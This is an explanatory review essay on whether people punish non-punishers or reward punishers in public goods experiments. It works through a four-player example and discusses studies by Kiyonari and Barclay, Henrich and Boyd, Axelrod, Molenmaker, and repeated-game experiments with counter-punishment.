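# Punishing non-punishers or rewarding punishers: the experimental evidence and its use for artificial agents

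## Why punishing rule-breakers is itself a cooperation problem

Groups often depend on contributions that each member would rather leave to others, such as work on a shared irrigation canal or the payment of taxes. Punishing people who contribute too little can keep contributions up. But punishing can take effort or money and risk revenge, while the whole group benefits from the improved behaviour, so each member does best when somebody else does the punishing. Researchers call this the second-order free-rider problem. The two most studied remedies are punishing members who fail to punish and rewarding members who do. Economists, psychologists and anthropologists have modelled both and tested them in experiments where people play for money. Computer scientists have studied the same problem in groups of artificial agents that learn by trial and error, for example in *Investigating the Impact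 of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023).

### The public goods game

Most of the experiments use a version of the public goods game. Each player receives points, which the experimenter later exchanges for money, and decides how many to contribute to a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and divides it equally among all the players, regardless of how much each contributed.

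Suppose four players, Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev, have 20 points each, and every point in the fund returns 0.4 points to each player. Each point contributed then produces 1.6 points for the group, but only 0.4 goes back to the person who contributed it. If all four contribute everything, the fund holds 80 points and each player ends up with 32, compared with 20 if nobody contributes.

Now suppose that Dev keeps his 20 points while the other three pay in theirs. The fund holds 60 points and returns 24 to each player, so Ann, Ben and Cara earn 24 and Dev earns 44. He would have earned 32 if he had paid in, so he gained 12 points by withholding. He would have gained the same 12 whatever the others did, because he loses 0.6 on each point he pays in. Players who care only about their own earnings will therefore pay nothing, and four of them will end with 20 points each instead of the 32 they would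 have earned if all had paid in.

Real players usually contribute something. In *Punishing free riders*, Shinada and Yamagishi (2007) had Japanese students play a close variant of this game once, in groups of three. Each student received 800 yen, and each contribution benefited only the other two players. Giving nothing was therefore the most profitable choice, but the students gave about 30% of their money on average.

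### Punishment and the second-order free rider

To study punishment, experimenters add a stage in which players see what the others paid in and may spend points to reduce someone's earnings. Doing this to a person who failed to cooperate is first-order punishment. If each punishment point costs the punisher 1 and the target 3, cancelling Dev's gain of 12 takes 4 points. If Ann spends them, Dev drops from 44 to 32, which is what he would have earned by paying in, and Ann drops from 24 to 20. Dev still has more than anyone else. Ben and Cara keep their 24. They are second-order free riders because they cooperated in full but left the cost of punishing to Ann.

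If the game ends there, Ann has spent points on punishing and gained nothing. If it continues and Dev pays in from then on, Ann, Ben and Cara each earn 32 in the next round instead of 24. Over the two rounds, Ann's decision to punish leaves her 4 points better off and Ben and Cara 8 points better off each. So punishing can benefit a player and still leave her behind those who did not punish. Henrich and Boyd (2001), citing Boyd and Richerson (1992), make the general point in *Why People Punish Defectors* that when the private benefit of punishing exceeds its cost, punishers may become more common at first, but only up to a modest share of the population. Cooperators who do not punish earn more, and people copy those who earn more.

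In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) dispute the common conclusion that second-order free riders make punishment insufficient by itself. They argue that a modest amount of punishment can produce a good deal of cooperation.

The benefit that Ann provides may also be larger than the example suggests, because a threat of punishment affects more than the people it threatens. Many players are conditional cooperators, who contribute if they expect others to. Shinada and Yamagishi separated the threat's direct effect from its effect on these expectations by having the experimenter do the punishing. Students contributed about 43% of their endowment on average when they knew that they alone faced possible punishment, and about 54% when all three players faced it. The increase came from the expectation that the others would now contribute too, and it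 benefits players who never punish as much as those who do.

*The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) cites laboratory and field data suggesting that people punish non-cooperators even in encounters that will never recur, where the punisher cannot benefit from the offender's reform. The puzzle is why these punishers don't lose out to people who behave like Ben and Cara.

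### What a fine or a reward would cost

Ann is 4 points behind Ben and Cara. Fining each non-punisher 4 points closes the gap by bringing Ben and Cara down to 20, while rewarding Ann with 4 points closes it by bringing her back up to 24. Both methods remove her disadvantage, but someone has to pay for either one, and the costs differ.

| What happens | Dev | Ann | Ben | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
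| Everyone pays in | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 128 |
| Dev withholds, nobody punishes | 44 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 116 |
| Ann punishes Dev | 32 | 20 | 24 | 24 | 100 |
| Ann also fines Ben and Cara 4 each | 32 | 17.3 | 20 | 20 | 89.3 |
| Instead, Ben alone rewards Ann with 4 | 32 | 24 | 20 | 24 | 100 |
| Instead, Ben and Cara reward Ann with 2 each | 32 | 24 | 22 | 22 | 100 |

At the same rate of 1 to 3, taking 4 points from a player costs 1⅓. If Ann fines Ben and Cara 4 points each, she spends another 2⅔ points and is still behind them, though by less than before. To draw level by fining them, she would have to take 12 points from each, which would cost her 8 in total. All three contributors would then hold 12 points, and Dev, the original offender, would hold 32.

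A reward that only moves points from one player to another leaves the group total at 100, but it passes the disadvantage to whoever gives it. If Ben gives the whole reward, he ends with 20 while Cara keeps 24, which is the position Ann was in before. If Ben and Cara each give part of it, each would still do better by leaving it to the other.

The table shows only what happens when fines and rewards are carried out, so it leaves out another difference between them. A fine can work as a threat without being imposed, but a promised reward has to be paid every time someone earns it. If Ben and Cara expect to lose slightly more than 4 points for standing by, they lose less by punishing Dev, and if they punish him, nobody has to spend points on fining them.

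### Four second-order acts, and two others

People can also enforce a rule with rewards. Ann could have left Dev alone and paid to give Ben and Cara a bonus for contributing, which would be a first-order reward. Her bonus would benefit others by making contributions more attractive, so they could free ride on it as they could on punishment. Experiments can therefore measure four second-order acts: punishing non-punishers, rewarding punishers, punishing non-rewarders and rewarding rewarders. Kiyonari and Barclay, in *Cooperation in social dilemmas* (2008), tested people's willingness to do all four.

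Researchers often also use "second-order" or "higher-order" punishment to mean counter-punishment or the punishment of antisocial punishers. In counter-punishment, Dev spends points to hit back at Ann because she punished him. Antisocial punishment would have occurred if Cara had spent points to hurt Ben, who contributed everything, and Ann might then punish Cara for it. Both acts take place in the same later stage of a game as the punishment of non-punishers, and both target somebody who punished.

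These acts have different effects on the incentive to punish free riders. Fining Ben for standing by encourages enforcement, whereas Dev's revenge discourages it. Punishing Cara for hurting a cooperator protects cooperators, but it gives nobody a reason to punish the next free rider. If a study reported only how many points players spent on punishing in the second round, readers could not tell whether a group was punishing bystanders or feuding.

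Even a precise count needs a target whose only failure was not punishing. Dev did not punish anyone either, but a player who takes points from him is most likely reacting to his withheld contribution. Ben is a better target because he contributed in full, saw the offence and could have punished it, but did not.

### Why theorists expected second-order punishment to be cheap

Olson argued in 1965 that rational, self-interested people will serve a common interest only if a separate incentive rewards or penalises them individually. But someone has to supply that incentive, and supplying it is also a public good. Shinada and Yamagishi credit Oliver (1980) with naming this the "second-order public good dilemma". Yamagishi studied the problem in the laboratory in 1986 by making group members pay for the sanctioning system. After that, theories that explained cooperation by punishment also had to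 explain why people punish.

Boyd and Richerson (1992), as Henrich and Boyd report their work, considered a strategy that applies the same rule at every level. Its followers punish people who do not cooperate, people who do not punish non-cooperators, people who do not punish those non-punishers, and so on. Failing to punish then carries a penalty at every level. The obvious objection is that each new level is a new expense for someone. (Payment into a punishment fund before anyone has offended can cut the regress short, as Dasgupta and Musolesi note.)

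Second-order punishment looked promising because the cost of punishing falls very quickly from one level to the next. Suppose that four players all intend to pay in and to punish, but each slips up on one occasion in a hundred. Over a hundred rounds, the other three players fail to pay in about three times in total, and punishing them costs Ann 12 points. She needs to punish a non-punisher only when one player fails to pay in and one of the two remaining players forgets to punish it. That happens about 0.06 times in a hundred rounds and, at 1⅓ points each time, costs her 0.08 points. The same arithmetic applies to rewarding punishers, who have little to do when offences are rare, but not to rewarding people who reward cooperators, because their work grows as cooperation spreads.

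Punishers still earn slightly less than second-order free riders, who cooperate but do not punish. Henrich and Boyd showed that conformity can offset this disadvantage. In their model, people mostly copy whoever earns more, but they also have some tendency to copy the majority. Let a group have *N* members, let each err with probability *e*, and let one act of punishment reduce the punisher's payoff by *φ* and the target's by *ρ*. When nearly everyone cooperates and punishes, a punisher earns only about *N* × *e* × *φ* less than a second-order free rider. For punishment to remain common, people must then give the majority a weight of roughly *eφ*/*ρ*, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the 1 to 3 ratio used above and an error rate of 1%, that is about 0.003. Without punishment, keeping cooperation common would take a weight above 0.5, which Henrich and Boyd consider implausible because a society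 that conformist could never adopt anything new. If conformity is too weak to sustain punishment directly, it can stabilize punishment at a higher level, where punishers lose less. Stable punishment at that level then makes punishing more profitable than not punishing at the level below, and so on down to cooperation itself.

The result explains how punishment stays common once it is common, but not how it becomes common. The group's benefit from cooperation also does not affect the comparison between cooperating and defecting, so the same mechanism would enforce a useless rule as firmly as a useful one. Henrich and Boyd were themselves sceptical of the version with endless levels of punishment. They doubted that real people punish so far up the chain, and wrote that the infinite recursion "seems like a mathematical trick".

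The premise that offences are rare also has a problem, which appears in the best-known simulation of the idea. Axelrod (1986), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, introduced the word metanorm for the willingness to punish someone who did not enforce a norm. His model had 20 simulated agents, each with a level of boldness (how readily it defects) and of vengefulness (how readily it punishes). Defecting earned an agent 3 points and took 1 from every other agent. Punishing took 9 points from the target and 2 from the punisher. Each opportunity to defect had a known chance of being seen by each of the other agents. Strategies that earned more points left more copies in the next generation. Axelrod concluded that the norm would collapse if agents punished only defectors. He then let agents also punish those who had seen a defection and not punished it, with the same point losses, and the norm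 took hold in all five of his runs.

Those runs lasted 100 generations. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt the model and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations, which was impossible on the computers of 1986. After 100 generations the norm was nearly always in place, as Axelrod had found, but later it usually collapsed. Once boldness is very low, agents defect only when others are very unlikely to see them. In this model, an agent that sees a defection and ignores it is just as unlikely to be seen. Lenient agents avoid the payoff loss from punishing and are seldom caught, so leniency spreads, and then boldness rises. When Galan and Izquierdo raised the gain from defecting from 3 to 10, the norm held in almost all runs, because more frequent defections exposed more of the non-punishers. They also cut the payoff losses for non-punishers and for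 the agents punishing them to a tenth, reasoning that people rarely scold a bystander as hard as an offender, and the norm collapsed quickly.

When offences are rare, second-order punishment, meaning the punishment of people who fail to punish, places little burden on those who carry it out. But if people can ignore an offence without being seen, rarity also weakens the threat of second-order punishment. Henrich and Boyd's model avoids this problem because its punishers fail to punish only through occasional error.

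Axelrod also gave each agent a single level of vengefulness that governed how it treated both defectors and non-punishers. Galan and Izquierdo thought the norm was unlikely to last without this link between the two kinds of punishment, because an agent could then follow the norm but avoid the payoff loss from enforcing it. Another replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, generally supported Axelrod's results but found the link unnecessary. In experiments with people, researchers can record whether those who punish free riders also punish those who let free riders off.

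## Kiyonari and Barclay's experiments: support for rewarders, not for punishers

Kiyonari and Barclay ran three experiments for *Cooperation in social dilemmas*. People played a cooperative game and could punish and reward each other, including for how others had used punishments and rewards. In the earlier example, this would let Cara spend points to reward Ann for fining Dev, or to punish her for not giving Ben a bonus.

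### What the participants supported

The participants gave one kind of enforcement their support and withheld it from the other:

| | When the enforcement was rewarding cooperators | When the enforcement was punishing non-cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Did people reward those who did it? | Yes | No |
| Did people punish those who failed to do it? | Yes | No |

Offering participants both reward and punishment made the result much more informative than a test of second-order punishment alone. If Cara could only punish, and didn't punish a non-punisher, she might have been saving her points or might not have seen the use of a second stage. But Kiyonari and Barclay's participants used both kinds of second-order sanctions in response to whether somebody had rewarded a cooperator, but not in response to whether somebody had punished a non-cooperator.

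Spending points is a demanding measure of support, because Cara could think well of Ann for punishing Dev and still prefer to keep her money. So Kiyonari and Barclay also measured approval, which costs participants nothing. Participants approved of punishers no more than they approved of non-punishers.

Participants could have rated Ben as highly as Ann and still cared about enforcement if they gave him the benefit of the doubt. He may have left Dev alone because he expected Cara to punish Dev, or because he thought the offence was too small to punish. So Kiyonari and Barclay also tested approval when the non-punishers were clearly unwilling to use sanctions to support cooperation, and participants still did not prefer the punishers.

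Kiyonari and Barclay's participants rewarded people who had rewarded cooperators, but they seldom punished non-punishers and did not readily reward punishers. These results support the first half of a common summary of the research, that people seldom punish non-punishers but gladly reward punishers, and contradict the second half. Other experimenters have found people who pay punishers, but Kiyonari and Barclay's results don't add to that evidence. The paper's subtitle may have contributed to the confusion, because it describes "second-order reward" as able to thwart free riding, and a reader thinking about punishment will naturally take that to mean rewarding punishers.

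Later authors can also misreport the result in the other direction. Molenmaker (2017), in *The (un)willingness to reward cooperation and punish non-cooperation*, a doctoral dissertation at Leiden University, correctly reports that people often reward those who reward, but not those who punish. Eleven pages later, he lists the same experiments among several studies as evidence that people punish those who punished non-cooperators. Punishing punishers would be active hostility, whereas refusing to reward them, or to approve of them more than of others, is closer to indifference.

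### How second-order rewards could pay for first-order rewards

In a conference abstract, *Punishing non-cooperators doesn't yield a solution to the problem of cooperation*, Kiyonari reports that people very rarely volunteered to punish non-punishers, but gave second-order rewards often enough to cover the cost of first-order rewarding. The abstract also reports that people did punish those who had failed to reward cooperators.

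An example shows how often others must reward a rewarder for her to recover what she spent. Suppose Dev has withheld his points and Ann, Ben and Cara hold 24 each. Ann spends 2 points on a bonus for Ben, which leaves her with 22, and at a rate of 1 to 3 he receives 6. Ben and Cara can each respond by spending 1 point to give Ann 3. If each of them does this a third of the time, Ann gets back 2 points on average, which is what she spent. Second-order rewards can therefore make up for what first-order rewarders spend even if most people give nothing most of the time. This depends heavily on the rate, because if each point spent on a reward delivered only one point, Ben and Cara would both have to reward Ann every time.

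Ben and Cara now spend points to reward Ann, so the free-rider problem has moved up a level. It has also become smaller, since they spend on average a third of a point each, compared with Ann's 2 points. Boyd and Richerson expected higher levels of punishment to require little spending because offences would be rare. In this example, the higher level requires little spending because each reward is worth more to Ann than the giver spends on it, and because two people share the expense.

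Punishing non-rewarders also helps. Without any second-order acts, Ann ends 2 points behind a contributor who never rewards anyone. If someone fines that contributor 1 point, Ann ends only 1 point behind.

Based on these results, Kiyonari suggested that rewards may have mattered more than punishment in the emergence of cooperation among unrelated people. For this to work, rewarders' costs must be covered, and the first-order rewards must also get people to cooperate, which they don't always do. In *Carrots without Bite*, Stoop, van Soest and Vyrastekova (2011) used a "public bad" game, in which players profit from harming the group, as fishers do when they overfish. Players could reward each other and return the rewards they received. The group did no better than it did without rewards. Earlier experiments that the three economists cite, in which players could give rewards only once, had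 found an improvement.

One possible reason is that second-order rewards can look the same as an exchange of favours. If Ben spends a point on Ann after she gave him 6, he may be supporting her efforts to encourage cooperation, or he may just be thanking her. The two of them could go on thanking each other regardless of how much anyone contributed. The punishment of non-rewarders is similarly ambiguous if the punisher is a cooperator who had hoped for the bonus. In both cases, Cara's choices would be better evidence than Ben's, since she gained nothing from Ann's reward and lost nothing when Ann gave none.

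Asian Scientist's *Does Giving Rewards Solve Social Dilemmas?* describes a later model by Okada and colleagues that combines first-order and second-order rewards. In the model, rewarding the rewarders keeps people from shirking their share of the work. It assumes a "linkage", meaning that anyone willing to give first-order incentives automatically gives second-order incentives too. Axelrod built the same kind of link into his simulated agents, but for punishment. Kiyonari and Barclay's results fit Okada's assumption better than Axelrod's. Many experiments have found people who will pay to punish free riders, and if Axelrod's link held for people, those punishers should also have punished the non-punishers.

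### Are people simply reluctant to punish?

An obvious explanation is that people dislike punishing anyone, whatever the offence. Molenmaker starts from research on the do-no-harm principle, people's reluctance to hurt someone even if the overall benefit is greater than the harm. Punishing a free rider hurts him directly while rewarding a cooperator hurts nobody, so Molenmaker expected people to be less willing to punish than to reward, even though both can raise cooperation.

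He tested this with bonuses and fines that were equal in cost and size of effect, which he described to participants without words such as "reward" and "punishment". In the first experiment, 122 Leiden students watched two people make choices in a game that the students did not play. Some students could then pay to reward a person who had cooperated a lot, and others could pay to punish a person who had cooperated little. The students who could punish did so less often, and by smaller amounts, than the others rewarded.

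The appendices to the dissertation report nine further experiments, several of them pilots. The table gives the share of participants who chose to use the sanction they had:

| What the participants did or saw | People | Chose to punish | Chose to reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched others in a public goods game of one round or several | 122 | 69% | 90% |
| Watched others share a common resource | 83 | 67% | 85% |
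| Sanctioned a group member over a common resource, or advised on it | 157 | 91% | 90% |
| Sanctioned a group member before or after learning the member's choice | 197 | 68% | 92% |
| Took part in a public goods game or only watched | 156 | 54% | 91% |
| Watched a high and a low contributor and could respond to both | 71 | 40% | 80% |
| Took part, or watched with or without a stake in the outcome | 284 | 63% | 88% |
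| Sanctioned after a task meant to cause shame, or a neutral one | 148 | 76% | 88% |
| Sanctioned after a task meant to cause guilt, or a neutral one | 147 | 66% | 92% |

(For the seventh experiment Molenmaker prints a reward rate of 97.9%, but the odds ratio he gives for the same data implies about 88%, so the table uses that.)

In eight of the nine experiments, fewer people punished than rewarded, although the difference in the shame experiment fell just short of statistical significance. The exception was the third experiment, where about nine in ten people used whichever sanction they had. Taking part in the game rather than watching it made no clear difference to whether people sanctioned.

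Molenmaker then combined 13 of his experiments, with 2,073 participants in all. The odds that a participant would reward were 3.4 times the odds that a participant would punish, which is roughly the difference between 88% and 68%. The amounts differed too, by almost one standard deviation. These are large gaps, and he reduced the risk of bias by including his pilots, since researchers tend not to publish disappointing ones. But the experiments all come from one research programme, and their results varied enough that Molenmaker warns against treating the combined figures as the true size of the effect.

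People's preference for rewards does not seem to come from rewards working better. Molenmaker cites a meta-analysis by Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange of experiments on whether rewards and punishments increase cooperation. The average effect was 0.70 standard deviations for punishment and 0.51 for rewards, with overlapping margins of error. The estimate for rewards rests on far fewer results, 33 compared with 154.

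Kiyonari and Barclay's participants punished non-rewarders but did not readily reward punishers. There is good evidence that people are less willing to punish than to reward, but that explains these results poorly. If the participants had simply disliked punishing, they would have let non-rewarders off, and they would have readily rewarded punishers, since doing so requires no punishing. The kind of enforcement they were asked to support mattered much more than the means they had to support it.

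The reluctance to punish also seems too weak to explain why second-order punishment was "very rare", though it would make it less common. In most of Molenmaker's experiments a clear majority of participants punished, and even in the one with the lowest rate, 40% did. The games and costs differ from Kiyonari and Barclay's, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

A related explanation is that people are lenient towards those who only fail to act. Molenmaker cites experiments by Janoff-Bulman, Sheikh and Hepp in which people disapproved more of someone who hurt others than of someone who did not help them. Consistent with this, his own participants preferred rewarding over punishing more strongly in public goods games, where a free rider keeps money that was already his, than in games where a player takes too much from a common stock. Ben, who keeps his points and leaves Dev alone,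 would then seem a very mild offender. But Kiyonari and Barclay's participants did punish people who failed to reward cooperators, and those people also just kept their points.

### Harm done by others, and doubts about motive

A better explanation has to account for people's objection to punishment that somebody else carries out. A dislike of harm might extend to harm done by others, but most of Molenmaker's evidence concerns harm that people would have to do themselves. He compared participants who decided alone with participants who decided jointly. Sole responsibility for the decision made people less willing to punish and had no comparable effect on their willingness to reward. This held whether or not they expected to answer to others for the decision, so Molenmaker attributes the reluctance to people's own sense of responsibility for the harm.

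Somebody with that kind of reluctance should be pleased to see Ann punish Dev, because she spares the others an unpleasant and expensive task. They might well pay her for it. Since Kiyonari and Barclay's participants did not pay, the explanation must also assume that people think less of Ann for harming Dev. Some of the research that Molenmaker reviews supports this assumption. People tend to judge harsh punishment of non-cooperators negatively and rewards for cooperators positively, and Sutter, Haigner and Kocher found more support for groups that reward than for groups that punish.

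If participants' only reaction was to dislike the harm, though, they should have approved of punishers less than of non-punishers. Kiyonari and Barclay report only that participants did not approve of punishers more. Perhaps participants valued what Ann did for the group but disliked how she did it, and ended up about neutral. Indifference would also fit the result.

Doubt about Ann's motives would also fit these results. When she spends 4 points to take 12 from Dev, she goes from 20 points behind him to 12 points behind, which a competitive player might do without caring about the common fund. When she spends 2 points to give Ben 6, she goes from level with him to 8 points behind, which a player who wanted to come out ahead would never do. An onlooker can therefore be more confident that a rewarder means well.

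Onlookers have some reason to be suspicious of punishers. *‘Altruistic’ and ‘antisocial’ punishers are one and the same* disputes the idea that people who punish low contributors are especially public-spirited. In its experiments, how much people punished did not correlate with how much they contributed to the public good. Cara would therefore learn little about whether Ann can be relied on to contribute from watching her punish Dev. Molenmaker also cites studies in which people punished mainly to give offenders what they deserved, and less to deter them. Cara might benefit from Ann's desire for retribution, but she need not feel that she owes Ann anything for it.

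Kiyonari and Barclay's test with clearly unwilling non-punishers does not separate the two explanations, because participants learn why Ben did nothing but still have to guess why Ann punished. An experimenter could separate them by making the punisher's motive plain, for instance by having the punishment come from someone who had nothing to gain from it and no grievance against the offender. If people had withheld support because they suspected the punisher's motive, they should now give it. Knowing that the punisher meant well should make much less difference if they object to the harm itself.

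## Repeated group games with a second round of punishment

If Cara fines Ben for not fining Dev, Ben may fine Dev next time, and Cara will then benefit from Dev's contributions without paying to punish him. Members of a lasting group therefore have a selfish reason to punish non-punishers that people who never meet again lack. Several teams of economists have looked for such punishment by having the same four people play a public goods game over many periods. After the usual round of punishment, players learn something about who punished whom and can punish again.

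Players can use the second round to counter-punish, to punish non-punishers or antisocial punishers, or to punish free riders they spared in the first round. The experiment's design determines which of these options players have and which the experimenter can tell apart afterwards.

### Revenge

After the first round in Nikiforakis (2008), players learned who had punished them and by how much, and could then punish only those people (counter-punishment). According to Stoop and colleagues, players who faced possible retaliation hardly punished in the first round, and their groups did no better than groups that could not punish.

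Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007), in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, compared the harm from revenge with the benefit of letting players correct each other's punishing. They had 120 students at the University of Rennes play for 20 periods in fixed groups of four. Contributions worked as in the earlier example, with 20 tokens per player in each period. A punishment point removed a tenth of what the target had earned in the contribution stage. The treatments differed in how many rounds of punishment there were and in what players knew about the earlier rounds:

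| Rounds of punishment | What players knew about earlier punishment | Average contribution (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| One | – | 15.5 |
| Two | Only who had punished the others | 16.2 |
| Two | Everything | 10.6 |
| Two | Only who had punished them | 7.2 |
| Five | Everything | 9.9 |

When players knew only who had punished them, they contributed less than half as much as with a single round of punishment. They earned 19.94 tokens per period on average, and would have earned 20 if everyone had kept their tokens and nobody had punished. When players knew only who had punished the others, they contributed slightly more than with a single round, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Players who knew everything contributed less than with a single round, though this difference was only borderline significant. Each average comes from six groups, which varied widely. Among the two-round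 groups that knew everything, one averaged 3.4 tokens and another 16.5.

Revenge lowers contributions partly by discouraging people from punishing free riders. In the treatment where players knew only their own punishers, those who had punished more than average reduced their punishment in the next period by about half a point for each punishment point they received in the second round. Some players seem to have sought revenge even when they could not tell who had punished them. They targeted people who had punished others heavily, apparently guessing that these people had punished them as well.

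With five rounds, players could also carry on feuds. In one group, a player who had contributed 12 tokens gave 5 punishment points to a player who had contributed nothing. The free rider gave 1 point back, the first player answered with 3, the free rider with 2, and the first player with another 2. Players in this treatment lost an average of 41% of their contribution-stage earnings to punishment, not counting what they spent on punishing others. Their average earnings stayed below 20 tokens throughout, so they would have earned more if nobody had contributed or punished.

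The threat of retaliation does not always do this much damage. *Punishment Can Support Cooperation Even When Punishable* (Fu, Ji and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar experiment with 240 students in Tianjin, China, who played 15 periods in fixed groups of four. In one treatment, players again learned only who had punished them and could then punish those people back, which they did after 29% of punishments. They still contributed significantly more than players who could not punish at all, and about as much as players with a single round of punishment. Only ten groups played this treatment, so the experiment could have missed a moderate drop in contributions, but probably not a collapse like the one in Rennes.

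One reason may be that players in Tianjin retaliated less often against people who had contributed more than they had. They retaliated after 28% of punishments from such people, compared with 62% of punishments from people who had contributed the same or less. Ann would therefore be much less likely to face retaliation for punishing Dev than Dev would for punishing Ann.

### Punishing those who punish cooperators

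This selective revenge can even help a group, because antisocial punishment is a common problem. In a 2004 working paper, *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman reanalysed two experiments that had only a single round of punishment. They found that 18% of all punishment, by value, hit the highest contributor in the group. Roughly 70% of this came from players who had been punished in the previous period. These players didn't know who had punished them and seem to have taken revenge on the most likely suspect. The highest contributors gave about 54 cents less in the next period for each dollar they lost to punishment.

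The three economists wanted to know whether groups would discourage these attacks if they could see them. They recruited 128 Brown University students, who played for 18 periods in groups of four. Each player received 10 experimental dollars per period and could pay 25 cents to take a dollar from someone else. After every third period, players saw how much each person had recently taken from below-average, average and above-average contributors, and could then punish again. They saw this information for their own group in half of the sessions, and for all 16 people in the session in the other half, without knowing which of them belonged to their group.

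Players punished antisocial punishers the most, but they also punished people who had punished free riders. Cinyabuguma and colleagues estimated the amounts with a regression. When players saw only their own group, each dollar someone had taken from above-average contributors cost that person about 86 cents in the second round, and each dollar taken from below-average contributors cost 29 cents. When players saw the whole session, the amounts were 49 and 38 cents.

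In the second round, high contributors, especially those who had lost money to punishment, tended to punish antisocial punishers. Low contributors who had lost money to punishment tended to punish people who had punished low contributors. The screen did not show who the victims were, so it is unclear how much of this was counter-punishment and how much was punishment on somebody else's behalf.

Antisocial punishment declined over the sessions, and in the last period nobody punished their group's highest contributor. But players who lost money for punishing free riders also punished less, and first-round punishment of every kind cost 44% less than in the two earlier experiments. Contributions averaged 8.0 and 7.4 dollars in the two versions, compared with 6.9 and 7.1 in the earlier experiments. The published article, *Can second-order punishment deter perverse punishment?* (Cinyabuguma, Page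 and Putterman, 2006), concludes that the second round improved contributions and efficiency slightly but not significantly. One would expect this if the second round protected both cooperators and free riders.

### Punishing those who stand by

The same experiment also tested Henrich and Boyd's idea that people punish those who fail to punish. In the own-group version, the regression implies that a player who had punished nobody lost about 32 cents in each second round. A player who had taken $3 from low contributors would have lost about $1.20, on top of the 75 cents spent on punishing. In the whole-session version, non-punishers lost almost nothing. In both versions, the second round put punishers even further behind second-order free riders, although under Henrich and Boyd's idea it should have helped them catch up.

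Denant-Boemont and colleagues found the opposite. In their second round, players who had given fewer punishment points than average received more, even after adjusting for their contributions. Below-average punishers who lost points in the second round also punished more in the next period. The result appeared both when players knew everything and when they knew only who had punished the others. It is the best evidence from these repeated games that people punish non-punishers.

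There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. The regression for each treatment uses 2,880 observations from just 24 people, who influenced each other for 20 periods. The paper mentions no correction for this, and without one the results look more certain than they are. The number of observations also looks wrong, since 24 people who can each punish three others over 20 periods produce only 1,440. The measure counts how few punishment points a player gave, whether or not there was a free rider to punish. When players had full information, those who gave more points than average also received somewhat more, which is hard to explain if players only wanted to encourage punishment.

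Even if the effect is real, it did little for cooperation, since contributions were not significantly higher in treatments where players could punish non-punishers than in treatments where they could not. Denant-Boemont and colleagues conclude that players were reluctant to punish others for failing to punish low contributors.

Fu and colleagues used a better measure of second-order free riding, recording whether players had failed to punish a low contributor when given the chance and whether they had punished nobody at all. Such players received, if anything, less punishment in the second round than other players. Fu and colleagues first tested this in a treatment where players saw all punishments and could punish anyone. They then ran a treatment resembling the one in Rennes, in which players saw only how others had been treated, and again found no sign that players punished non-punishers.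 Players who had punished more in the first round received more punishment in the second, even when their targets had been free riders.

Two of these three studies found that non-punishers were punished least, and the third found an effect that the Tianjin experiment did not reproduce. All the players had a stake in the contributions, so uninvolved observers might still treat non-punishers differently. But Kiyonari and Barclay's participants also seldom punished non-punishers, so that result was probably not due only to the game they played. Most members of lasting groups did not try to make others share the work of punishing, even though they stood to gain from doing so.

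### What changes when everyone can see who punished whom

Kamei and Putterman, in *In Broad Daylight* (2015), studied when a second chance to punish helps or harms a group. They assigned 324 Brown University students to 81 groups of four, which stayed together for 15 periods. Each player had 20 points per period, as Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev did, and the same rates for contributing and punishing.

The eight treatments differed mainly in what players learned about punishment, whether they could respond in the same period or only after the next contributions, and whether the screen displayed past behaviour. The losses in the last column include what punishers spent. All averages are per player and period.

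| Whose punishing players saw | When they could respond | Past behaviour displayed | Contribution | Earnings | Lost to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's (fixed labels) | – | No | 14.0 | 25.5 | 2.9 |
| Everyone's | Next period | Yes | 16.7 | 28.3 | 1.7 |
| Everyone's | Same period | No | 14.9 | 26.4 | 2.6 |
| Everyone's | Same period | Yes | 18.3 | 29.5 | 1.5 |
| Nobody's (shuffled labels) | – | No | 14.5 | 26.6 | 2.1 |
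| Their own punishers' | Next period | Last period only | 16.5 | 28.0 | 1.8 |
| Their own punishers' | Same period | No | 10.3 | 23.5 | 2.7 |
| Their own punishers' | Same period | Yes | 13.7 | 26.6 | 1.6 |

In the first four treatments, players kept the same label throughout, so others could recognize them across periods. In the last four, the computer shuffled the labels every period. Players who saw all the punishment in their group could also respond by punishing anyone, whereas players who saw only who had punished them could punish only those people in a same-period second round. The two kinds of treatment therefore differ in more than information, and Kamei and Putterman leave separating the effects to later research.

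Kamei and Putterman compared six treatments with a reference treatment that had fixed labels. Contributions were significantly higher in only one of the six, where players saw everything, could respond in the same period and were shown past behaviour. Contributions averaged 18.3 points in that treatment and 14.0 in the reference treatment. If the treatment had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time. But if none of the six treatments had an effect, the chance that at least one comparison would produce a result this strong is roughly 8%.

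Contributions were lowest, at 10.3 points, when players could strike back only at their own punishers, in the same period and without being shown any history. The drop from the reference treatment with shuffled labels was only marginally significant (p = 0.082), but it agrees with what Nikiforakis, and Denant-Boemont and colleagues, found under similar conditions. When players had to wait until after the next contributions to strike back, they contributed 16.5 points, so the delay seems to have removed the harm. Kamei and Putterman suggest that returning to the group task may cool people's anger and give the intended target a chance to behave better.

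They found no evidence that punishment of non-punishers explains these differences. In the two treatments where players saw everything and had a second round in the same period, regressions showed no significant increase in punishment for people who had left low contributors alone. The estimates were in that direction, as was a marginally significant one from the treatment where players had to wait a period, so a small effect remains possible.

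Kamei and Putterman also looked for players who had punished nobody in the first round and were then punished in the second. They report, without giving an exact number, that the large majority of these cases could be explained as delayed punishment for low contributions. In the version without a display of the past, players had good reason to delay, because nobody could find out who had punished whom in the second round and punishing then was safe from revenge. Players in that version imposed only about a quarter as much first-round punishment as players in the reference treatment, and made up most of the difference in the second round.

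Players also rarely punished someone for punishing a third person who had cooperated. Kamei and Putterman think the treatments differed mainly because punished players retaliated differently. In the most successful treatment, players retaliated after 5.6% of punishments from someone who had contributed more than they had, and after about 43% of punishments from someone who had not. In the least successful treatment, they returned fewer points for each point of antisocial punishment than for each point of punishment that a low contributor had received from a higher one.

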